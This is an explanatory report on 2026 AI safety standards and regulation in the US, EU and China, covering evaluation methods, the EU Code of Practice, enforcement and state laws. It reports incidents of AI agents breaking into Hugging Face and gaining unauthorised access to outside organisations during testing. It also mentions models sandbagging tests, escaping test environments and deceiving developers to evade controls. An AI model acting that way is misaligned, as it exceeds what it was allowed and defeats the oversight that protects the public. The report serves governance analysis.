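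NIST does its work on frontier models through a centre that began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and "SI" in its documents generally means AI.

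CAISSI helps industry develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security. It has no mandate to approve or block models. Its publications in 2026 are mostly about how to test well:

- A January draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.
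- NIST AI 800-3 deals with the statistics of test scores. NIST tried its method on 22 frontier models and three common tests, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.
- Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, describes October's ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing, especially with unreleased models or reduced safeguards.
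- In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft for comment until 22 February 2027.

NIST also asked for comments on a broader method in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). It has four stages, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), and helps organisations build their own tests where a standard test doesn't fit.

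The uplift draft could matter most for safety thresholds. Uplift is the extra ability people gain from a model's help. A shared method for measuring it would make results easier to compare between companies that now use different baselines. The statistical work also helps, because a company that ties a safeguard to a test score needs to know whether a small change in the score is noise.

NIST is also having tests built. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks meant for government agencies. These tests and methods improve how risks are measured, but developers or legislators still have to write the rules for which results should keep a model from being released.

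### Europe's late standards

Standards have more legal force in Europe, where CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard are presumed to conform with the legal duties it covers.

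EN 18286 is the first standard to get through this process. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that "This standard changes everything", which seems overstated for a document about governance, documentation and life-cycle control. EN 18286 overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but an ISO certificate doesn't bring the same presumption of conformity.

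The other main standards are further behind. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that the enquiry on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, began more than 15 months late. The enquiry on cybersecurity began about eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

| Standard | Subject | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | September 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
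| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | August 2025 | May 2026 | January 2027 (forecast) |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | February 2025 | May 2026 | May 2027 (forecast) |

The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also did not go to members until May 2026. The joint committee responsible has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on standards and quality. The published ones include a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

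These delays have already changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites late standards as one reason compliance was a heavier burden than expected. The EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

None of these standards appears to target the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC concerns the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, a category the Act defines mainly by use. A simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk, while a frontier model in a general chatbot may not be. The cybersecurity draft would give objective criteria for judging whether a measure achieves its security goal. Frontier developers could use these criteria too, but the standard wouldn't give them a presumption of conformity for their duties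 as model providers. The Commission points to the EU Code of Practice for those duties.

### China sets pass marks

Chinese standards are more specific, though they mostly cover different harms. The main one for chatbots and similar services is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI, in effect since November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but regulators draw on such requirements when they review services before public release. The standard developed from a 2024 technical document that required providers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and their models to answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. A separate standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory.

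In July 2026 a research centre under China's industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for models. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654 also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the benchmark probably uses that list. The builders plan to combine automated stress tests with human oversight to reduce false answers, data leaks and jailbreaks.

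Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, a pass mark gives a tester something definite to check. The Chinese list mainly covers forbidden content, discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of people's rights, so a model could score 95% on such questions and still help a skilled attacker break into a power grid. China's experience shows that a standards body can put a number in a safety requirement, but choosing a sensible number is much harder for a rare catastrophe than for a bad answer in a chat.

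### Should governments wait for international standards?

The software industry wants governments to build on international standards instead of writing local ones. BSA (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, made this case in an August letter opposing California's SB 813, which would have the state register private organisations to audit AI systems. BSA argued that companies develop and sell AI across borders, so a separate Californian scheme could make the state an outlier and leave businesses and consumers with less clarity. It wanted governments to support the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which has published more than 20 standards, and it recommended the NIST framework for companies' own risk programmes.

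Some of BSA's criticisms of SB 813 are persuasive. The bill would not require auditors to have minimum experience or any recognised accreditation, which the ISO system already provides for. It would also make an audit against an "identified" standard relevant in a lawsuit without specifying who identifies the standard. A company could reasonably fear that a voluntary audit would become compulsory in practice.

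BSA's argument that AI auditing is too immature for a state scheme is weaker. Auditing methods are immature, but an international committee faces the same problem and will probably take longer to fix it. Having 20 standards also doesn't help much if none of them sets a threshold for bioweapons assistance. Europe chose to rely on formal standards for high-risk AI and postponed the duties when the standards were late. A government that waits for a standard on frontier models could have no binding rules during the years when capabilities grow fastest.

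International committees are political too. CAISI's mandate includes working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. There is little evidence yet on how well AI standards work. A report for NIST only sketches a possible way to evaluate whether they promote innovation, reduce harm and increase public trust.

International standards make the most sense for subjects where experts already agree and differences between countries bring no benefit, such as auditors' qualifications or the way evaluators report uncertainty in a test score. Capability thresholds and safeguards against the newest attacks are poor candidates for now, because a committee would have to settle them before researchers have. A law can refer to a document that is quicker to produce for these subjects, then switch to a formal standard when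 a good one exists. The AI Act already lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is available.

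## How does the European Union define the state of the art?

The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The AI Act uses the phrase without defining it. The Code's definition comes from its safety chapter, written by the independent experts Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. It requires developers that rely on the Code to keep up with a field that changes every few months. To fine a developer for falling behind, the European Commission has to show where the forefront was.

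### What the AI Act requires

*Article 55* of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose harms could spread across the EU. These providers have four duties:

- They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the Union.
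- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- They must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

Only the duty to evaluate mentions the state of the art. The duty to reduce risks doesn't specify how far a provider must reduce them.

A provider can show compliance by following a code of practice or, once one exists, a harmonised European standard, or by other means the Commission judges adequate. The standards now being drafted are for high-risk systems, so for now a frontier developer has to choose between the Code and its own approach.

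The Code offers less legal protection than a harmonised standard, which would bring a presumption of conformity. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

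Under Article 56, the Commission must assess whether such codes cover the legal duties and publish its conclusion. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote that provision in July. It removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU, a power that might have affected companies that never signed the code.

### When is best practice enough?

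Many of the Code's requirements call for "appropriate" measures, which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. An appropriate measure can be best practice, state of the art, or something newer still. A developer first has to determine what the risk requires, and then how advanced the method must be.

Samwald and colleagues write that developers will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent. If the model fails a cheap quiz on basic chemistry even after the developer has trained it on chemistry, that result might be conclusive. If it answers most of the questions correctly, the quiz can't rule out the risk, and the developer needs the best tests available, such as a controlled trial of how much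 better people do with the model's help. Few cheap tests are likely to be conclusive for today's leading models.

The Code is stricter about measuring risks than about reducing them. It requires methods that are at least state of the art for evaluating a model, working out how it might cause harm, estimating the risk and checking whether safeguards withstand attack. The safeguards themselves only have to be appropriate, which in practice will often mean state of the art but gives developers more room to argue about which ones they use.

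Under the Code, a method also advances the state of the art if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons while letting through ordinary medical research would be an advance over one that blocks both.

### The ten commitments

A company that signs the safety chapter makes ten commitments:

1. It adopts a state-of-the-art safety framework, follows it and keeps it up to date. It must finalise the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market.
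2. It identifies the systemic risks its model could create. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity.
4. It sets criteria for acceptable risk and goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks meet them.
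5. It puts safeguards in place, such as filters or staged access, that are robust enough against deliberate attempts to get around them.
6. It protects the model and its infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access. A model that is less capable than at least one freely downloadable model is exempt.
7. It gives the AI Office a model report, normally by the time it releases the model. For its most capable models, it usually has to update the report at least every six months.
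8. It makes people at all levels of the company responsible for managing the risks, and gives them the staff, money, information and computing power to do so.
9. It reports serious incidents to the AI Office. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.
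10. It documents how it carried out the chapter and, where this is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, publishes summaries of its framework and model reports.

### How a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable

The fourth commitment depends on the two before it, so an example has to start with identifying the risk. In this example, a developer is about to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

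Cyberattacks are on the Code's fixed list of risks, so the developer can't dismiss them as irrelevant. To identify risks that aren't on the list, the developer starts from five broad types, such as risks to public health or to fundamental rights, and then considers features like how fast the harm could spread and how hard it would be to reverse. After identifying a risk, the developer writes scenarios for it, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks in several countries at once.

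Next the developer gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, perhaps from incident databases, interviews with security experts and a comparison with rival models, and uses it to design the tests. Testers must draw out at least as much ability as the criminals in the scenario could. If the criminals could retrain the model on attack code or connect it to hacking tools, the testers should do the same. They also have to minimise the risk that the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, and allow for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected abilities.

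Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too. If the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, it can proceed without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer then traces the path from the model's abilities to the harm. The gang would have to find a flaw, write code to exploit it, move through the hospital's network and shut down its systems. The model might help a lot with some of these steps and hardly at all with others. The developer uses this analysis to estimate how likely and how severe the attacks would be. It could pair a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, but the Code also accepts a single word such as "moderate", so even a state-of-the-art estimate can be fairly crude.

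The developer decides by comparing the results with the tiers in its framework. Suppose one tier begins where a model can complete half the steps of a realistic attack without human help, and this model completes 40%. The developer has to add a safety margin to the 40%, because the tests may have missed some of the model's abilities, the model may improve after the assessment, and users may get around the safeguards. If these could plausibly add 15 percentage points, the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier and apply that tier's planned safeguards.

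If the risk is still unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that it soon will be, the developer must take steps such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model. It must also add safeguards and assess the risk again. The rule covers development as well as release, so in principle it could stop a training run. The developer must use the best available methods to find out that its model is at 40%, but it sets the 50% limit itself and justifies it in writing.

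### Lighter treatment for similar models

The Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The comparison applies to each risk separately, so a model might qualify for lighter treatment on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

A reference model must either have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have received its report, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also have detailed knowledge of the reference model and no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes the developer has this knowledge if it built the reference model.

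The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference on simple state-of-the-art tests, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also not know of anything about the model's design or safeguards that would make it materially riskier.

For a risk where the model qualifies, the developer doesn't need external evaluators before release and doesn't have to give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It still has to identify the risks and run the simple tests. If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a dangerous ability in it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete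 the steps it skipped.

This is sensible for a model such as a smaller and cheaper version of one that the developer has already assessed, but risk could still build up unnoticed. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If each new model became the reference for the next, many minor gains could add up to a large one. This can happen only if a lightened assessment counts as a full one, and the Code is unclear about whether it does. Allowing references from before July 2025 is less worrying. Nobody had to assess those models under the Code, but they are weak by current standards, so a new frontier model would score well above them.

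### Who signed the Code?

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller companies that the safety chapter probably doesn't cover, because it applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

xAI signed only the safety chapter of the Code, and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. A signatory's own policy may not match the Code. In December 2025, METR found that xAI's policy lacked a commitment, required by the safety chapter, to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests.

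Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. If their models pose systemic risk, they have the same legal duties as signatories. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the Commission's powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A non-signatory could, for example, submit its own risk policy and test results, and the Commission would judge whether they achieve what Article 55 requires. This gives the company some freedom, but it can't know in advance what the Commission will accept.

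Signing the Code can also help a company that later breaks the law. Under the Act's provision on fines, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Providers have had to comply with the rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, as the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains. Until then, it had to rely largely on cooperation.

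The European Commission can now demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. A company that refuses, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine even if its model is safe.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the office must first consult the AI Board, and it can act if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the Scientific Panel is one likely trigger. The European Commission recruited 60 independent experts for this panel, which advises the AI Office on risks and evaluation methods.

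When the European Commission evaluates a model, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it request the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work after checking their ties to the company. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

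The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, which include all the largest developers. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first share its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

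This procedure could take a long time compared with the life of a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if the evidence suggests at first sight that a company has broken the law and there is a risk of serious damage.

### The expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began by requesting information, and by late August it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One question was whether models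 run in environments they cannot break out of.

Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

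The next step would be formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

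Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose models, so they argue that it didn't require developers to contain models that were still in testing.

The Commission can reasonably reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would add little if the duties began only at release. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar approach that would treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed a Code that covers the period before release. Their signatures can't extend the Act's scope, but they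 make it awkward for either company to argue that nobody expected it to manage such risks.

The Act also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. This exclusion is of limited help to the Commission, because the phrase appears to mean planned trials outside the laboratory, and a model's escape from a supposedly isolated test is hard to describe as a planned trial.

The exclusion for models not yet on the market shouldn't apply if customers could already use the model. The case is harder for an unreleased model. The Commission's reading still seems more natural, though a court could well disagree. If a court applied the exclusion, the Commission would have little power over testing and training, even though the UK's AI Security Institute has found that risks now emerge during development.

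### Who has to prove where the forefront is?

A standard tied to the forefront of the field can change without new legislation. If researchers publish a much better way to test models, that alone can require a developer to update its model report. Every signatory also has to review its framework at least once a year.

The definition doesn't identify the forefront. Suppose one company builds a monitor that catches 95% of its agents' attempts to escape a test environment, while its rivals' monitors catch 70%. If one company's method can set the state of the art, the rivals are behind the state of the art even if they have never seen the better monitor. If most leading companies have to accept the method first, the state of the art becomes almost the same as best practice, even though the Code says it goes further.

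A workable reading probably lies in between. The state of the art would include methods that a developer could reasonably obtain and that good evidence shows to be better than the accepted ones, even if few companies use them yet. However, a company that publishes a better safeguard would then raise the standard for itself as well as for its rivals. Some companies may therefore prefer not to publish, although the Code encourages them to share their methods.

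To fine a developer, the Commission has to prove a breach of the Act, and falling short of the Code is not automatically a breach. The Commission would need evidence of what the state of the art was when the developer made its decision, possibly a year or more before the case, and experts could easily disagree about that.

The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) helps the Commission by requiring signatories to keep a justification for each best-practice, state-of-the-art or more innovative method they rely on, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Developers therefore have to explain their choices before the Commission has to challenge them. Requesting information should also let the AI Office compare how dozens of companies handle the same problem, which few outsiders can do. But Agence Europe reported, before the enforcement powers took effect, that only 40 of the office's 140 staff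 worked on AI safety. A large developer could probably assign more people than that to defend a single case.

The first cases will therefore probably not depend on exactly where the forefront is. A company that gave an agent hacking tools and left a route to the internet open would be behind the forefront however it was defined. The Commission would find it much harder to win a case against a company that used last year's best test when a better one had been available for three months. If the Commission brings only easy cases, the standard it enforces will be close to common practice, even though the Code sets a much higher one.

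The AI Office could reduce this problem by publishing, perhaps twice a year, the methods it considers state of the art for each of the four risks on the Code's fixed list. It already chairs a taskforce of signatories that could help prepare the list of methods, and signatories are meant to interpret the Code in line with the office's guidance, so this would need no new law. Some developers would do only what was on the list. But all developers would know what the regulator expected before they released a model, and the Commission would have a dated document to rely on if they ignored it.

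## How do American laws and bills define best practice?

American laws on frontier AI mostly leave best practice undefined. California requires the largest developers to explain how they take account of best practice, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. A 2026 California bill would have had a state commission write safety standards, but legislators removed that provision about two weeks before the governor signed the bill.

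California's Attorney General has to prove that a company broke a promise in its own safety framework, which is a simpler task than the European Commission's.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

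The law covers a company as soon as it starts training a model above the 10^26 threshold. The count includes later training such as fine-tuning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by building a model in stages. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

The law deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways:

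- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Information doesn't count if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A company therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions, though Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold might allow that excuse.

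Every large frontier developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. The first is how the company incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Others include its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security for unreleased weights and response to incidents. The framework must also cover how the company manages risks from using its own models internally, such as a model getting around staff oversight.

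### A duty to describe

The law defines twelve terms, but not "best practice" or "standard." It also doesn't specify how many companies have to agree before a practice counts as industry consensus.

Suppose one company writes that it matches each of its safeguards to the NIST framework, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follows the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on testing. Another writes that it reviews relevant standards every year and adopts those it considers suitable. Both have described an approach, though the Attorney General could perhaps argue that the second description is too thin to count. The Attorney General couldn't use this provision to argue that the second company's safeguards are too weak, because the provision sets no required level for them. The first company's safeguards might also be weak, since none of the documents it follows limits how dangerous a model can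 be.

SB 53 mentions best practice in two other places. Legislators wrote in the findings that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice". The law encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed best practice. Both passages concern what companies publish, not how safe their models are.

### A duty to keep promises

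A large developer must also comply with its own framework. If a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make bioweapons, and then releases a model without that test, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If the framework says only that the company "may consult" outside experts, releasing the model without that test would not violate the framework.

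The same maximum penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks or its compliance. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. Only the Attorney General can bring these cases. Smaller frontier developers also have duties, including a basic report on each new model, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

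Late amendments cut the maximum fine per violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. Several violations could add up to more, but the law doesn't explain how to count them. If a company leaves out a promised safeguard for a year, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or many.

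A company can also lower its own standard without anyone's approval. It must review its framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Having to explain a weaker policy in public is some deterrent, though probably a small one if rivals are weakening theirs too.

The Attorney General also has to find out that a company broke its promise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analyzes an earlier draft that required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. The state relies instead on incident reports, whistleblowers, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use, which companies normally submit every three months. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger to the public. The late amendments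 removed that protection for contractors.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

In August 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, as Barmann reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

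California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI knowingly built and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. He also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

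Public nuisance is an old, broad legal claim about conduct that harms a community, and it doesn't depend on what a company promised in a framework. A court that accepted the claim might have to decide which safeguards OpenAI needed, a question SB 53 leaves to developers. Public nuisance law could therefore define adequate safety in California before the state's AI law does. The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and no court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

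### What California still has to decide

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies some ways to check it. Contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, so the group knows the field well but isn't entirely disinterested.

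Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's early choices will affect for years how it manages AI risks. Their examples are which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort information about incidents.

The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of who is covered. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Companies can tell in advance whether they will pass a computation threshold, but this is hard to verify because outsiders mostly have to guess how much computation a model used. For example, CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that only three models had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. If a developer builds an equally capable model with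 computation below the threshold, its framework doesn't have to cover that model. The department can recommend a fix, but legislators would have to pass it.

Getting developers to publish more detailed frameworks might not require a new law. The Attorney General can already penalise a large developer for failing to publish a "compliant document", and could explain in non-binding guidance what a compliant description looks like. On best practice, the guidance could recommend that a company name each standard it considered, the parts it follows, and its reasons for rejecting the rest. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a similar document, called a Statement of Applicability. The guidance would still not set a level of safety, but readers could see which company had rejected a practice that its rivals accept.

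Incidents are probably the most urgent problem. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow, and theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

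The Hugging Face break-in isn't known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI could have argued that it was reportable only if the models had used deception of that kind. The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is injured. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. A good first step would be to revise its definition of a reportable incident, which could leave out one of the best-known incidents of 2026.

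### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow the same basic design. Kodama and Chen note that New York requires faster incident reports and more detailed frameworks than California. Illinois's most important addition is an annual outside audit.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
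| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

CSIS reports that legislators removed mandatory audits and whistleblower protection from early versions of RAISE. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported the law.

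The Illinois audit is an advance because someone other than the company checks whether it kept its promises. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) sets out what the auditor must report: whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls. The company publishes a summary, and the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can see the full report.

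Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These cover how auditors work, such as how they sample records or handle conflicts of interest. They don't set a standard for the developer's safeguards, so a company with a modest framework could get a clean report by following that framework fully.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is less persuasive for basic requirements than for technical methods. A rule that outsiders must test a model for bioweapons risks before release would probably stay relevant for years, and none of the three states appears to have such a rule.

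### How SB 813 lost its standards

The original 2025 version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let private organisations define best practice. The Attorney General would choose one or more "multistakeholder regulatory organisations", and each would certify AI models and applications under its own plan. Before certifying one, the organisation would have to find that the developer had exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not modify it.

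In return, the certificate would be a defence against lawsuits over injuries from the certified product, unless the defendant had caused the harm intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) gives the example of a company that puts certified self-driving software in its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't hold the company or the software's developer liable.

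The bill's opponents had quite different reasons:

- The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such lawsuits, argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards. If a private certifier's standards were poor, victims would lose their rights for nothing.
- A coalition including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to handing a government power to private bodies with so little direction.
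- The California Chamber of Commerce complained that "heightened care" and other key terms had no objective criteria, and that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers.
- TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to use established bodies such as ISO. It also worried that the certifiers would leave out industry's views.

The committee's staff added that certifiers would compete for customers, which would tempt them to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, also had a clear conflict of interest, though that doesn't make the idea wrong. Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself and told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify.

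McNerney agreed to weaken the protection so that a certificate would create only a presumption that the developer had taken due care. A victim could rebut that presumption with evidence. Supporters, including a group of academics and AI experts, argued that independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency.

By mid-2026, the bill instead had the state define good practice. A seven-member commission, including two people from AI businesses, would write two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would set criteria for checking whether a system met California law. To meet an "advanced safety standard", a system would have to substantially exceed the minimum, incorporate emerging best practices and achieve demonstrable results. Auditors with proven expertise, called independent verification organisations, would check systems against the advanced standard.

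This version no longer promised developers a presumption of due care, so critics focused on the standards instead. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, banking, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, with public comment and court review. TechNet pointed to similar plans in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that companies could face conflicting versions of best practice.

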